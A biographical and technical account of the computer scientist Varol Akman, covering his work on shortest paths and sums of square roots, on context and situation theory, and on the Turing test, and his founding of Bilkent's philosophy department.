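# Varol Akman: career and work of a Bilkent computer scientist and philosopher of AI

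## How was Akman trained, and how did he move from geometry to AI?

Varol Akman is a Turkish computer scientist who began in computational geometry (the study of algorithms for problems about shapes, distances and positions), moved to artificial intelligence, and later founded a philosophy department. He earned his first two degrees in Ankara in 1979 and 1980 and a doctorate in the United States in 1985. After three years in the Netherlands, he joined Bilkent University in Ankara in 1988 as an assistant professor of computer engineering. He became an associate professor in 1990 and a full professor in 1995. He was also the first chair of Bilkent's philosophy department, from 2002 to 2015, and he retired in 2024. Akman gives these dates in *Curriculum Vitae of Varol Akman*. Bilkent University's staff page, *Varol Akman*, gives the same dates for his posts in the Netherlands and at Bilkent,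 but doesn't date his degrees or retirement.

Akman earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Middle East Technical University and, a year later, a master's in computer engineering there. For his master's thesis, supervised by Esen Ozkarahan, he designed and built the hardware and software of front-end and controller systems for RAP, a database machine (a computer made specially for searching stored records). In 1980 he went to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State on a Fulbright scholarship, and he stayed until 1985.

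His doctoral advisor there was W. Randolph Franklin, and the two kept publishing together for years, mostly on geometry and computer graphics. Their topics included how to leave hidden lines out of a drawing of a solid and how to describe a solid by repeatedly cutting a box into eight smaller boxes. This work involved little AI, but Akman showed an early sign of interest in the field in 1985, when he reviewed *Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Winston and Brown, for a newsletter.

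### Shortest paths around obstacles

Akman's doctoral problem was to find the shortest route between two points in a space containing polyhedra, which are solid bodies with flat faces, without passing through any of the bodies.

On a flat map the same problem is fairly easy. A string pulled tight around polygons bends only at their corners, so a program can list the corners, connect every pair that has a clear line between them, and search the resulting network for the shortest route. In three dimensions the string usually bends somewhere along an edge, which has infinitely many points. LaValle's planning textbook gives this as the reason the corner method does not extend to three dimensions (section *Euclidean shortest paths*).

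Unfolding the faces makes the shortest path easier to find. If the string runs over two faces that meet at an edge, turning one face about that edge, like a hinge, brings both into the same plane. This doesn't change any length on either face, so the shortest path over the fold becomes the shortest path in a plane, which is a straight line.

A cube with sides of length 1 shows how this works. The path has to go over the surface from one corner to the opposite one, crossing an edge at distance x from that edge's near end. Its length is then

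√(1 + x²) + √(1 + (1 − x)²).

With x = 0 the path runs along an edge and then along the diagonal of a face, and the length is 1 + √2, about 2.414. With x = 1/4 it is about 2.281. Unfolded, the two faces make a rectangle of 1 by 2, and its diagonal crosses the edge exactly halfway, at a length of √5, about 2.236. (The straight line through the middle of the cube is shorter, √3, but the cube is in the way.)

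On the cube, the path can cross any of six edges and have the same length, by symmetry. On a box of 1 by 2 by 3, the straight unfolded path has length √18, √20 or √26, depending on the edge. Unfolding therefore helps only if one knows which edges the path crosses, and in what order. The difficulty is that a solid with many faces has many possible sequences.

The difficulty of finding a shortest path depends on the setting. For the surface of a single convex polyhedron, Pak (2026), in *Convexity is overrated*, cites a bound by Mount under which the number of possible face sequences grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of corners, and Sharir and Schorr had an early exact algorithm by 1986. With several obstacles, the path leaves the surfaces and crosses open space from one edge to another, where there is no fixed face to unfold. Bajaj showed in 1985 that even with two edges,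 a bending point can be the root of a polynomial of degree 20 that cannot be written using ordinary arithmetic and roots. Canny and Reif proved in 1987 that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which hardly anyone expects to exist. If a path slightly longer than the shortest is acceptable, fast methods have existed since Papadimitriou's of 1985.

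Canny and Reif published their proof in 1987, two years after Akman's thesis. That same year, Springer published the book he made from the thesis, *Unobstructed shortest paths in polyhedral environments*, a 103-page volume in its series of computer science lecture notes. Akman had also written with Franklin and Verrilli in 1985 about Voronoi diagrams with barriers. A Voronoi diagram divides a region according to which of several given points is nearest. When there are barriers, distance is measured along the shortest route around them.

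### Is a sum of square roots at most a given number?

Once the search has narrowed to two candidate paths, deciding which is shorter is a research problem of its own. If the paths bend only at points with whole-number coordinates, then by Pythagoras' theorem the length of each straight piece is the square root of a whole number, so the length of a path is a sum of square roots.

Such sums can be very close. Suppose one path has pieces of length √10 and √11, and another has pieces of length √5 and √18. Both are 6.479 long to three decimals, but the first is longer by about 0.0002. Repeated squaring proves this without decimals. Squaring both sums and cancelling leaves √110 against 1 + √90. Squaring and cancelling again leaves 19 against 2√90, and squaring once more gives 361 against 360.

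In 1986 Akman and Franklin published a five-page note in the bulletin of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science on the general question of whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at most L, given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a limit L. *USSR is in P/poly* (2023) traces the question back to a 1976 paper by Garey, Graham and Johnson on problems such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest tour, whereas Pak credits it to O'Rourke (1981).

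*Bounding the Sum of Square Roots via Lattice Reduction* (2009) notes that in practice a computer can usually settle the comparison quickly by calculating more digits until the two sides differ. But nobody knows how many digits the worst case needs.

Eisenbrand, Haeberle and Singer (2023) describe the standard guarantee in *An improved bound on sums of square roots via the subspace theorem*. It uses the difference of the two sums, here √10 + √11 − √5 − √18, and every version of it with other plus and minus signs. Keeping the first sign fixed, there are eight versions. Their product is a whole number (here 16), and none of them is larger than 13. So the difference cannot be smaller than 16/13⁷, or about 0.00000025, and a calculation to that precision is sure to give the right answer. The true difference is several hundred times larger. But each additional root doubles the number of versions,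 and for a sum of a hundred roots the guarantee requires more digits than any computer could write down. Differences small enough to need that precision may never occur, but no one has proved this. Exact ties are not a problem, since Blömer found a fast test for them.

Forty years after the note, the question is still open. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (Elder, 2026), dated 25 November, lists as unsolved whether one can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The question isn't even known to be in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *$\exists \mathbb{R} \subseteq \textsf{CH}$* (Meiburg, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote almost entirely, places it in the second level of the counting hierarchy, a series of problem classes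 built on machines that can tell whether more than half of an enormous number of computations end in "yes". This is the tightest upper limit so far, but it is still far above polynomial time.

Elder explains why OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming (finding the best solution under a set of linear inequalities), published in a preprint of 24 November, doesn't provide a way to solve the problem. Stating "x is at least √a" as a linear condition requires putting √a itself into the input, and √a is the number that causes the difficulty. The quadratic condition x² ≥ a avoids this because it needs only whole numbers. The preprint's extension to such conditions handles one root, but it doesn't apply to two or more in the encoding Elder examines.

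Pak proved in November 2026 that finding exact shortest distances is NP-hard even on the surface of a single four-dimensional convex body. Pak also proved that a fast method for finding those distances would answer the square-root question, which links the two problems from Akman's doctoral years more closely.

### The Netherlands and intelligent design systems

Akman went from Rensselaer to Utrecht University as a visiting assistant professor for 1985–86, and then to CWI, the Dutch research centre for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, as a senior researcher until 1988. At CWI he worked with Paul ten Hagen in the Department of Interactive Systems. Some of his work there was still in graphics, including an algorithm for removing hidden surfaces from a picture, but he also began working on intelligent computer-aided design.

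In 1990, Akman and ten Hagen published a theoretical framework for intelligent design programs with Tetsuo Tomiyama of the University of Tokyo. Such a program would store and draw the shape of a part, as ordinary design programs do, but would also contain knowledge about designing and about how the finished product behaves. An earlier chapter, on a language for coding design knowledge, appeared in 1987 under the pseudonym Bart Veth. Akman explains in a footnote that the name stood for himself, ten Hagen, Tomiyama and three colleagues.

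This is how he came to AI, a fairly short move for a geometer. To predict what will happen to a reactor when a valve sticks, a program needs some physics as well as the valve's shape.

In *The Power of Physical Representations*, the main product of this period, Akman and ten Hagen give the example of a failing pressure regulator in a reactor. They presented the paper at a workshop on intelligent design systems in Veldhoven in April 1988 and issued it as a CWI report in May. Akman was already back in Ankara when *AI Magazine* printed it in the fall of 1989. That same year, the Turkish research council gave him its Young Scientist award.

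Akman and ten Hagen wrote about commonsense reasoning, the way people effortlessly reach everyday conclusions, such as that a dropped ball speeds up. Patrick Hayes had proposed writing down in logic what ordinary people know about objects, movement and liquids, a project he called naive physics. Akman and ten Hagen thought that a program should start from real physics, partly because people's own ideas are often wrong. In a study by McCloskey, college students shared a theory of motion much like the medieval one, in which a push leaves a store of force inside the object. On a similar problem, which asked how a ball moves after it shoots out of a spiral tube, more than half the subjects drew the wrong path.

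The difference in method is clearest in their discussion of NEWTON, a program that Johan de Kleer wrote in the 1970s. A small block starts from rest on a frictionless track, slides down into a dip, up the other side and onto a straight ramp, and the program has to determine whether it reaches the top. NEWTON first lists what could happen at each stage, such as sliding on, sliding back or falling off, which gives a tree with five possible histories. It then rules out branches by calculating the speed at one point after another. If the speed at a point is an imaginary number, the block never gets there.

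According to Jill Larkin, a researcher on physics teaching whose account Akman and ten Hagen follow, a physicist would skip all this and reason from energy. Without friction, the total energy stays the same. The block is still at the start and again at its highest point, so at both moments all its energy is due to its height. It therefore climbs to its starting height, and it reaches the top of the ramp only if the top is no higher than that. Akman and ten Hagen wanted programs to reason with such invisible entities (energy, forces, fields) and the laws that govern them.

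They also listed things that existing programs could not predict. Kuipers's QSIM predicted from a few equations that a ball thrown upwards rises, stops and falls back. But the user had to supply the equations, including constant gravity, so QSIM could never predict that a ball thrown fast enough leaves the earth for good. And no program they knew of could predict that water in an open jar slowly evaporates, because nothing visible happens from one moment to the next and the cause is the movement of molecules.

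The examples make a good case that physics gives shorter and more general solutions. It is less clear whether a program could find them, because Akman and ten Hagen describe no program that does. Much of the skill lies in choosing how to look at a problem. One may treat a sliding block as a point, but not a rolling ball, since its rotation matters. They use energy for a rocket escaping the earth and balance forces for a satellite in orbit, because the nature of each problem suggests the method to someone who has studied physics. A program would need some way of making that choice, and they had not yet decided even how to represent the knowledge, though they leaned towards frames, which are bundles of related facts and formulas.

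Akman and ten Hagen recognized another difficulty and asked why people are so good at predicting what the things around them will do, yet so bad at physics. If people can make these predictions without using the conservation of energy, perhaps a program could too. They left the limits of reasoning without physical laws for a later project.

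## What did he and his students work on at Bilkent in the 1990s?

Akman received the Young Investigator award of METU's Parlar Foundation two years after joining Bilkent's computer engineering department. It was his second early-career prize, after one from the research council.

His main subject in the 1990s was context, the background assumptions and circumstances on which a statement's meaning or truth depends. For example, "It is raining" is true or false only relative to a place and a time. A listener fills these in without noticing, but a program that stores the sentence as a fact will still treat it as true next week in another city.

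Rules have the same weakness. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the example of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The patient would die of diarrhoea long before the drug killed the bacteria.

In his master's thesis, *Contexts and Situations* (1994), Akman's student Mehmet Surav argued that spelling out every circumstance in the sentence itself can't work for natural language, because people often lack full information about the circumstances. His example was "Engineering Building is to the left of the Library", said on the Bilkent campus. The sentence is true from one viewpoint and false from another. From the rector's residence it is arguably neither, since the library is behind the Engineering Building.

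### Situation theory

Akman used situation theory, which Jon Barwise and John Perry proposed in 1983 and Keith Devlin later refined. In situation theory, a sentence is evaluated against a situation, a limited part of the world that someone picks out, such as a card game or this afternoon's weather in Ankara. Many logical theories of meaning use a complete possible world instead.

Information about a situation comes in units named infons. An infon consists of a relation, the things it relates, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the relation holds:

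⟨⟨has, Alice, ace of hearts, 1⟩⟩

If Alice has the ace in game s, then s supports this infon, and we write ⊨ between s and the infon. No real situation supports the same infon with both a 1 and a 0, though Alice may have the ace in one game and not in the next. A situation can also leave a matter open. The card game, for example, doesn't settle whether it is raining outside.

"It is raining" becomes

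⟨⟨raining, l, t, 1⟩⟩

where l and t are parameters, or blanks, for a place and a time. An anchor is a function that fills the blanks, for example with Ankara and noon on 3 May 1994. The result is an infon that the weather there and then either supports or doesn't.

Surav applied this approach to "Carl Lewis is running," said by someone watching the 1992 Olympics on television. The context supports infons giving Barcelona as the place of the championship and 1992 as its time. Together with the rule that a runner runs where the championship is, these yield ⟨⟨running, Lewis, Barcelona, 1992, 1⟩⟩. If the speaker were watching Lewis train outside the window, the place and time would be different. Someone still has to decide which context applies, and Surav conceded that finding the right anchor is difficult.

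The last ingredient is the constraint, which links one type of situation to another. For example, if there is smoke, there is fire, and if Alice slaps Bob, she touches him. Many everyday constraints hold only under conditions that nobody mentions. In *Modeling Context with Situations* (1995), Surav and Akman retell Barwise's example about his nine-month-old daughter, Claire. When Claire rubbed her eyes, she was sleepy, and for months her parents used this to decide when to put her to bed. In early summer it began to fail, because she was allergic to some pollen that also made her rub her eyes.

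Barwise kept the rule but added the background condition that pollen is absent. The notation S ⇒ S′ | B means that situations of type S involve situations of type S′, given B. One can therefore conclude in winter that Claire is sleepy, but not in summer, when the condition fails. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because a new fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

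### BABY-SIT and the Yale Shooting Problem

Akman published a first paper on context with Erkan Tin in 1990. The two then developed BABY-SIT, a programming environment based on situation theory and the subject of Tin's 1995 doctoral thesis at Bilkent, *Computational situation theory with BABY-SIT*. The user declares objects, puts infons into situations and writes constraints. One sample constraint, that a block drops if nothing supports it, recalls Akman's earlier work on physics. It has the background condition that gravity exists, which the program assumes unless told otherwise.

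In *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT* (1997), Tin and Akman compared BABY-SIT with two earlier systems, PROSIT, by Nakashima and colleagues, and ASTL, by Black. PROSIT has no types of situation, so a programmer has to create particular situations and put facts into them to link smoky situations to fiery ones. ASTL has types, but it reasons only backwards, from a question to the facts that would answer it. BABY-SIT and PROSIT can also reason forwards, drawing conclusions as soon as a fact is added. Only BABY-SIT rejects self-contradictory situations and allows constraints with background conditions. It has all twelve features in the comparison, though Tin and Akman chose the features.

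They demonstrated the system on the Yale Shooting Problem, a test case by Hanks and McDermott. Mary loads a gun at time 0, waits, and fires it at Fred at time 2. The expected outcome is that Fred dies, but to reach it a program must infer that the gun is still loaded at time 2, which the problem doesn't state.

A natural remedy is to assume that things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens, and that as few abnormalities as possible occur. Unfortunately, this allows two histories. In one, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each contains one abnormality, so the assumptions don't favor the first.

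Tin and Akman borrowed their solution from Yoav Shoham. A rule in Shoham's causal theories distinguishes conditions that must be known to be true from conditions that may be assumed unless they are known to be false. The rule for the gun is roughly that if the gun is known to be loaded at time t, and it isn't known that anyone empties it or that Mary fires it at t, then it is loaded at time t + 1.

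The program starts at time 0 and moves forward, adding only what the rules yield:

- Mary loads the gun at time 0, so it is loaded at time 1.
- The program knows of nobody emptying or firing it at time 1, so it is loaded at time 2.
- Mary fires at time 2, so at time 3 Fred is dead and Mary hears a noise.

The history in which the gun unloads itself never comes up, because no rule produces it.

In BABY-SIT each moment is a situation. Facts that must be known go into the body of a constraint, and facts that can be assumed become background conditions. Applying the constraints creates the next moment. This is slightly awkward, because the constraint that keeps the gun loaded and the one that keeps Fred alive each create a new situation, and further constraints have to combine the two. But the circumstances are easy to change. If the user specifies before the shot that there is no air, Fred still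 dies but Mary hears nothing.

Shoham's procedure needs a copy of each general rule for every moment, so the theory grows with the length of the story. BABY-SIT can keep the rules general, but it infers that the gun stays loaded from a rule a programmer wrote about loaded guns, with a list of what might interfere. Tin and Akman showed that situation theory can express an existing theory of reasoning about time, without claiming a new one. They also noted that the line between what one must know and what one may assume depends on the context.

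### Formalizing context with Mehmet Surav

Surav's September 1994 thesis lists Akman as his advisor. (The catalogue entry for Tin's thesis lists no advisor.) Surav and Akman turned the ideas in Surav's thesis into the 1995 workshop paper and a 1997 article. In 1996, *AI Magazine* published their survey of other people's attempts to formalize context.

The survey centres on McCarthy's proposal. He wrote ist(c, p) for "proposition p is true in context c". In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, it is true that Holmes is a detective, and the number of his wives is 0, but his mother's maiden name has no value. McCarthy declined to define a context. He thought asking what a context is was like asking what an element of a group is in algebra, where anything that obeys the rules will do.

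Akman and Surav wanted an account of context that would be useful in programs. With explicit contexts, a program could search only the relevant part of a large store of knowledge, choose between senses of an ambiguous word, and hold statements that would otherwise contradict each other. For example, a temperature of 37 degrees is high in a weather report but normal in a medical examination. They also wanted formulas that could refer to contexts like any other object, and rules for lifting, which means carrying a statement from one context to another.

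R. V. Guha, who used contexts in the commonsense database Cyc, gave a simple example of lifting. Fred tells Chris, "I like that flower pot to your left." Chris doesn't hear him and then moves, so the pot is now on Chris's right. To repeat the message, Fred has to say "to your right" instead.

The proposals in the survey differ on what a context is. Guha's contexts are small theories of limited topics, each with its own vocabulary. Giunchiglia gave every context its own language, axioms and rules of inference, and connected contexts by bridge rules. Buvač and Mason developed ist into a logic and proved it decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. Shoham held that every statement has a meaning in every context and only its truth varies, whereas McCarthy allowed that some contexts lack the words to express a given statement.

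The systems also differ in whether they can run into paradox. Attardi and Simi had shown that McCarthy's lifting rules may do so unless they are stated in an outer context. Akman and Surav judged McCarthy's and Guha's systems unsafe and four others safe. They didn't know whether Barwise's approach, and therefore their own, was free of paradox.

*The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling* (Akman and Surav, 1997) gives the fullest account of their own model. It treats a context as a type of situation that supports facts, represented as infons, and rules, represented as constraints. Their main example is the examination of a master's thesis. In Surav's thesis, the candidate in the example was Surav himself, with Akman as his advisor. The 1997 paper used a fictional student instead.

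The context s supports these infons, among others:

⟨⟨advisor, Acker, Sullivan, 1⟩⟩
⟨⟨jury member, Leyner, Sullivan, 1⟩⟩
⟨⟨jury member, Kraft, Sullivan, 1⟩⟩

A university regulation puts advisors on their students' juries. Written as a constraint, ⟨⟨advisor, a, b, 1⟩⟩ involves ⟨⟨jury member, a, b, 1⟩⟩. The background condition is ⟨⟨kinsman, a, b, 0⟩⟩, because an advisor who is related to the student may not serve. Anchoring a to Acker, the advisor, and b to Sullivan, the student, leads to the conclusion that Acker is on Sullivan's jury.

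This depends on what happens if the context contains nothing about whether Acker and Sullivan are related. In their example, Akman and Surav have s support the infon that the two are not related. A later footnote describes a more lenient test, in which the inference goes ahead unless the opposite of the condition is found. BABY-SIT uses this second test, which is also closer to how people reason, but it can allow a relative onto the jury if the relationship is missing from the context.

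They reworked a proof by McCarthy about toy blocks to show that the model could handle lifting. One context contains a timeless theory of blocks, including the rule that if x is on y, then x is above y. Another contains facts with a time attached, such as that block A is on block B at the moment S₀. McCarthy brought the rule into the context of that moment and applied it there. Akman and Surav instead took the fact to the timeless theory, concluded that A is above B, and brought the result back. The anchor still recorded S₀, so they could restore the time.

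The result is the same as McCarthy's, so the example shows that their model can do this job, but not that it does it better. A drawback is that Akman and Surav needed two relations with different names, where McCarthy could use one word, "on", with two arguments in one context and three in the other. In 1995 Surav and Akman attributed this to the philosophy of situation theory, in which a relation has a fixed number of places.

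Their list of unfinished work from that year included relations in time, a programming tool for testing the model, and puzzles about who knows what. Surav acknowledged in the thesis that it named no specific area of application, and the survey ended with the remark that innovative applications of formal contexts remained relatively unexplored.

Their treatment of the rule that birds fly shows a more basic difficulty. The background conditions listed are that there is air and that the bird is not a penguin, followed by an ellipsis. Akman and Surav recognized that one can't list everything that might interfere, so some "and so forth" is always necessary. Situation theory provides a place to put the conditions, but no way for a program to determine which ones belong there. As Barwise had noted, even the person who states a rule may not know which conditions belong.

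### Work with other colleagues

The other projects varied widely, according to abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. With Müjdat Pakkan, Akman studied sets that can contain themselves, which ordinary set theory forbids. Peter Aczel's hyperset theory represents sets as graphs, so a set whose only member is itself is a point with an arrow back to itself. Pakkan and Akman's program HYPERSOLVER solves equations about such sets. Murat Ersan and Akman built a prototype that reasons about buying and selling, including barter, loans and payment by instalments. With Bilge Say, Akman examined what punctuation contributes to the information in a text. In a 2004 paper, Akman, Vladimir Lifschitz and three others tested the language of the Causal Calculator, a program that answers questions about actions, on two invented worlds, one with a zoo and one with traffic.

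### Context as a social construct

Akman took a different direction in a paper he presented at a symposium at MIT in November 1997, the same year as his article with Surav. He published it in a linguistics journal as *Rethinking context as a social construct* (2000). He still considered formal work on context healthy and important, but he wrote that AI researchers were making "a grave mistake" in limiting themselves to it, because there seemed to be only so much to say about formalized contexts. He cited his article with Surav on this point.

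One reason was that even a plain sentence like "The cat is on the mat" depends on a great deal of background, including gravity and a mat of normal size lying flat. Orthodox semantics gives each sentence a logical form that is supposed to be independent of context. Akman thought this approach had worked well for toy examples but was misdirected in general. But the psychologists Clark and Carlson had complained in 1981 that context explains very little if it includes everything a listener could possibly draw on.

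Akman therefore looked for help in fields that study how people narrow context. The sociolinguist John Gumperz had described cues, such as a speaker's style or dialect, that show listeners which parts of the background matter. In one of Gumperz's case studies, a native and a fluent non-native speaker of English used these cues differently, and their communication broke down. Akman also borrowed an idea from literary theory, Wendell Harris's suggestion that a reader's total context is the reader's experience. Akman added that experience is social, since people acquire it by growing up in a particular society.

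He also used a story from the sociologist Harvey Sacks about Phineas, a four-year-old who was pretending to be a passenger on a ship made of tables and chairs. Miss D., an adult "on board" with him, asked him to fetch some thread from a drawer. Phineas answered that he couldn't get out while the ship was going. Miss D. could step out of the game whenever she needed something, and assumed that he could too.

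One could represent both contexts as types of situation, each with its own facts and rules. It is harder to explain how two people in the same room come to be in different contexts, and how they resolve the difference. Phineas called to the captain to stop the ship. After some objection, the crew brought it to a landing stage, and he got out, fetched the thread and came back on board.

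## How did a computer scientist come to found a philosophy department?

In 2000, Akman published his paper on social context and a 56-page survey of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its written conversation from a person's. Much of the survey is about the philosophy of mind, which he had been teaching himself since his years in the Netherlands. By 2002, he was running a new philosophy department.

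Saygin, Cicekli and Akman titled the survey *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*. Ayse Pinar Saygin, the first author, had a mathematics degree from Middle East Technical University and had written a master's thesis at Bilkent under Cicekli, *Turing test and conversation* (1999). She went on to a doctorate at UC San Diego, and her staff page at the university lists her as an associate professor of cognitive science.

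UC San Diego's *Your Brain on Androids* (2011) describes one of her later studies, which used brain scans to examine how people react to androids. Twenty people watched videos of a person, an android modelled on that person, and the same android stripped to its metal and wiring. The response to the intact android, which looked human but moved like a machine, stood out. Saygin interpreted this to mean that the brain expects appearance and movement to match.

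Ilyas Cicekli works on language processing and machine translation. According to *Ilyas Cicekli's Home Page*, he taught at Bilkent from 1992 to 2011 and then became a professor at Hacettepe University, also in Ankara, where he chaired the computer engineering department from 2021 to 2024.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too ambiguous, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions by teletype from another room, and the interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

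Most later writers left out the part about gender. In their version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Saygin and her coauthors accepted that the test had changed and gave their own explanation of why Turing set it up so strangely.

They argued that the machine's real competitor is the man rather than the woman. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30 games out of 100, the machine has to fool them about 30 times to do as well. Comparing their scores is fair because both are pretending to be something they are not, and both have the woman as the standard to imitate. In the simplified version only the machine pretends, so there is no measure of how well a person would do at pretending.

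They pointed out that Turing could have used a simpler game with one interrogator and one player, but chose one that allows a comparison. His sample questions are about poetry, arithmetic and chess, which nobody would ask to find out someone's sex. They took this as a hint that he needed the woman only for fairness.

This explains the first version of the game well. But later in his paper, Turing has a man play the woman's part against the machine and doesn't say whom the man should imitate. Saygin and colleagues assume that both the man and the machine are still imitating a woman. One could equally conclude that Turing had lost interest in the woman by then, and the questions about chess also fit that reading.

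### Philosophers' objections

The survey gives particular attention to an objection by the philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its answers came from its programmers.

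Nobody could build this machine. If each line could be any of only a thousand sentences, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible twenty-line conversations, many more than there are atoms in the Earth. Block later proposed storing just one reply to whatever the judge says, which reduces the number to 10³⁰, still far too many. But Block was arguing about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be imaginable.

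John Searle made a similar point about understanding with his Chinese Room thought experiment. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room where he answers Chinese messages by following a rule book written in English. He would seem fluent to people outside but understand nothing, and he thought the same would be true of a computer that passed the test by running a program.

Akman and his coauthors replied that people also judge one another by behavior. We ask a stranger the way to the post office without first checking how the stranger's mind works. They argued that if behavior is good enough evidence for humans, it should be good enough for machines, at least until there is better evidence. They also wanted anyone arguing for or against the test to propose a more or less feasible way of passing it.

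That is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe about an actual machine, but it doesn't answer Block, who never claimed that anyone would build his machine. The survey partly concedes this by crediting Block with showing the weakness of relying on behavior.

Robert French worried instead that no machine would ever pass the Turing test. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a thing can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes and bats fail. French thought the Turing test similarly tested only for human intelligence, and that an interrogator could always expose a machine by asking about associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal. Most people would say no, because it calls up words like "ugly" and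 "blob".

Saygin, Cicekli and Akman agreed that the Turing test was hard and that it measured a human kind of intelligence, which they accepted because it is the only kind we know. In their view, a machine that passes should count as intelligent, while one that fails may be intelligent anyway. They also liked James Moor's suggestion that passing is evidence of thinking, which later discoveries could overturn. Moor's view gives them a better answer to Block than their demand for a machine that could actually be built. If someone opened up a successful program and found a giant list of conversations, they could change their minds about whether it was thinking.

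### Psychiatrists, janitors and chatbots

The survey's chapter on the social sciences includes Judith Genova's interpretation of the game. She argues that Turing used the man and the woman to question whether gender is a natural category. John Barresi wanted to replace the test with one for a whole society of machines, which would have to keep its culture developing for, say, several million years.

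In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues tested PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. It kept scores for fear, anger and mistrust, which changed with the conversation and affected its replies. Eight psychiatrists interviewed patients and the program by teletype without knowing that a program was involved, and 33 more read the transcripts. When Colby's team asked them which interviewees were human, they did no better than chance. In a further test with other psychiatrists, 48% answered correctly.

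PARRY did this by spotting keywords, with almost no analysis of language. According to the survey, psychiatrists expect a paranoid patient to say odd and irrelevant things, so the program's mistakes looked like symptoms.

Programs in the Loebner contest needed similar tricks. Hugh Loebner had run it every year since 1991, offering $100,000 to the first program to pass an unrestricted test. The first contest had six programs, four humans and ten judges. Some judges mistook programs for people, and one woman was mistaken for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

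Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won four of the first five contests, largely by changing the subject in long and baffling sentences. Thom Whalen's program played Joe, a night cleaner in trouble over a stolen radio. Joe read no books or newspapers and had no television, which made his ignorance plausible, but his repeated replies revealed that he was a program. Converse, the 1997 winner, opened with a story from the previous night's news and then followed nearly the same script whatever the judge typed.

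The survey's advice to programmers was more far-sighted than the contest. The survey recommended programs that learn, and one method it listed was using statistics on which words tend to occur together. Modern language models develop that idea much further.

Language models have also passed the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who uses Internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that character.

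So a version of Joe's trick still matters, though the program behind it is far better. French had assumed that a machine would need to live like a human to acquire human associations, but language models get many of them from text. By the survey's rule, GPT-4.5 should count as intelligent, unless a five-minute conversation is too short. According to the survey, contestants should ideally be able to handle conversations of any length.

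### Editing on Turing and context

Akman did a lot of editing around this time. In 2000 he introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* on the philosophical foundations of AI, and with Patrick Blackburn he edited an issue of the *Journal of Logic, Language and Information* on Turing.

The rest was on context. Akman lists a 2001 volume of conference papers, *Modeling and Using Context*, edited with Paolo Bouquet, Richmond Thomason and Roger Young. Three more special issues followed:

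- *Foundations of Science* (2002), with Bruce Edmonds
- *Language & Communication* (2002), with Anita Fetzer, on contexts of social action
- *Journal of Pragmatics* (2003), with Carla Bazzanella, on the complexity of context

None of these three is a computer science journal. He still studied context, but by now he discussed it mostly with linguists and philosophers.

### Founding the department

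Akman told the story of the department in *Bilgisayar profesörü felsefeyle ne yapar?* ("What does a computer professor do with philosophy?"), an interview with Bilkent's magazine in autumn 2003.

The plan for the department came from Bilkent's rector, Ali Doğramacı. Akman believed that Doğramacı had been considering it for about ten years, and the two had discussed it for much of that time. Doğramacı wanted expert advice, so he invited well-known philosophers to Bilkent one by one, including Donald Davidson, the American philosopher of language and mind. These meetings led to the conclusion that the department should teach analytic philosophy, which emphasizes clear statement and explicit logical argument.

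Akman didn't say why the rector chose a computer scientist as chair. The reasons probably include the years of conversations and Akman's research, which focused on logic and meaning throughout the 1990s.

Akman told the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog that the university had formally established the department in late 2002 (*New Philosophy Department at Bilkent University in Turkey*, 2004). Teaching began in 2003 with eight students. Another twelve were still in the preparatory year, learning English, the language of instruction at Bilkent.

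Akman and his colleagues modeled the department on Princeton's, adopting the idea that philosophy students should also study other subjects so that they could carry ideas between those subjects and philosophy. Students could take courses in physics, biology, psychology, history, literature, art and a second foreign language, such as German or Latin.

First-year students had to take mathematics. Akman thought any graduate without basic mathematics and computer science was missing something important. He also called mathematics the most analytic science and noted that many articles in analytic philosophy journals contain some.

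Akman wrote about the department again in a 2009 essay for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, "The war against mediocrity and cliché". For some years almost 80% of the students the department admitted had full scholarships, and that year's scholarship students came from the top 1.5% of more than 1.5 million applicants to Turkish universities. Students had to read *The Republic* and *Leviathan* themselves rather than books about them. Akman (2009) also names eight philosophers who had visited, including Davidson, Bernard Williams, Timothy Williamson and Sarah Broadie.

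He wrote that Bilkent was a pioneer among the private universities then starting philosophy programs. Its program started before the one at Koç University, which he also mentions. Koç University's *Philosophy* dates the department there to 2008.

### Why analytic philosophy?

In the interview, Akman began his case for the analytic approach with Plato and Aristotle. He said that we enjoy them because we understand what they are saying, even if we disagree with it. In his view, writing that isn't clear and logical isn't philosophy.

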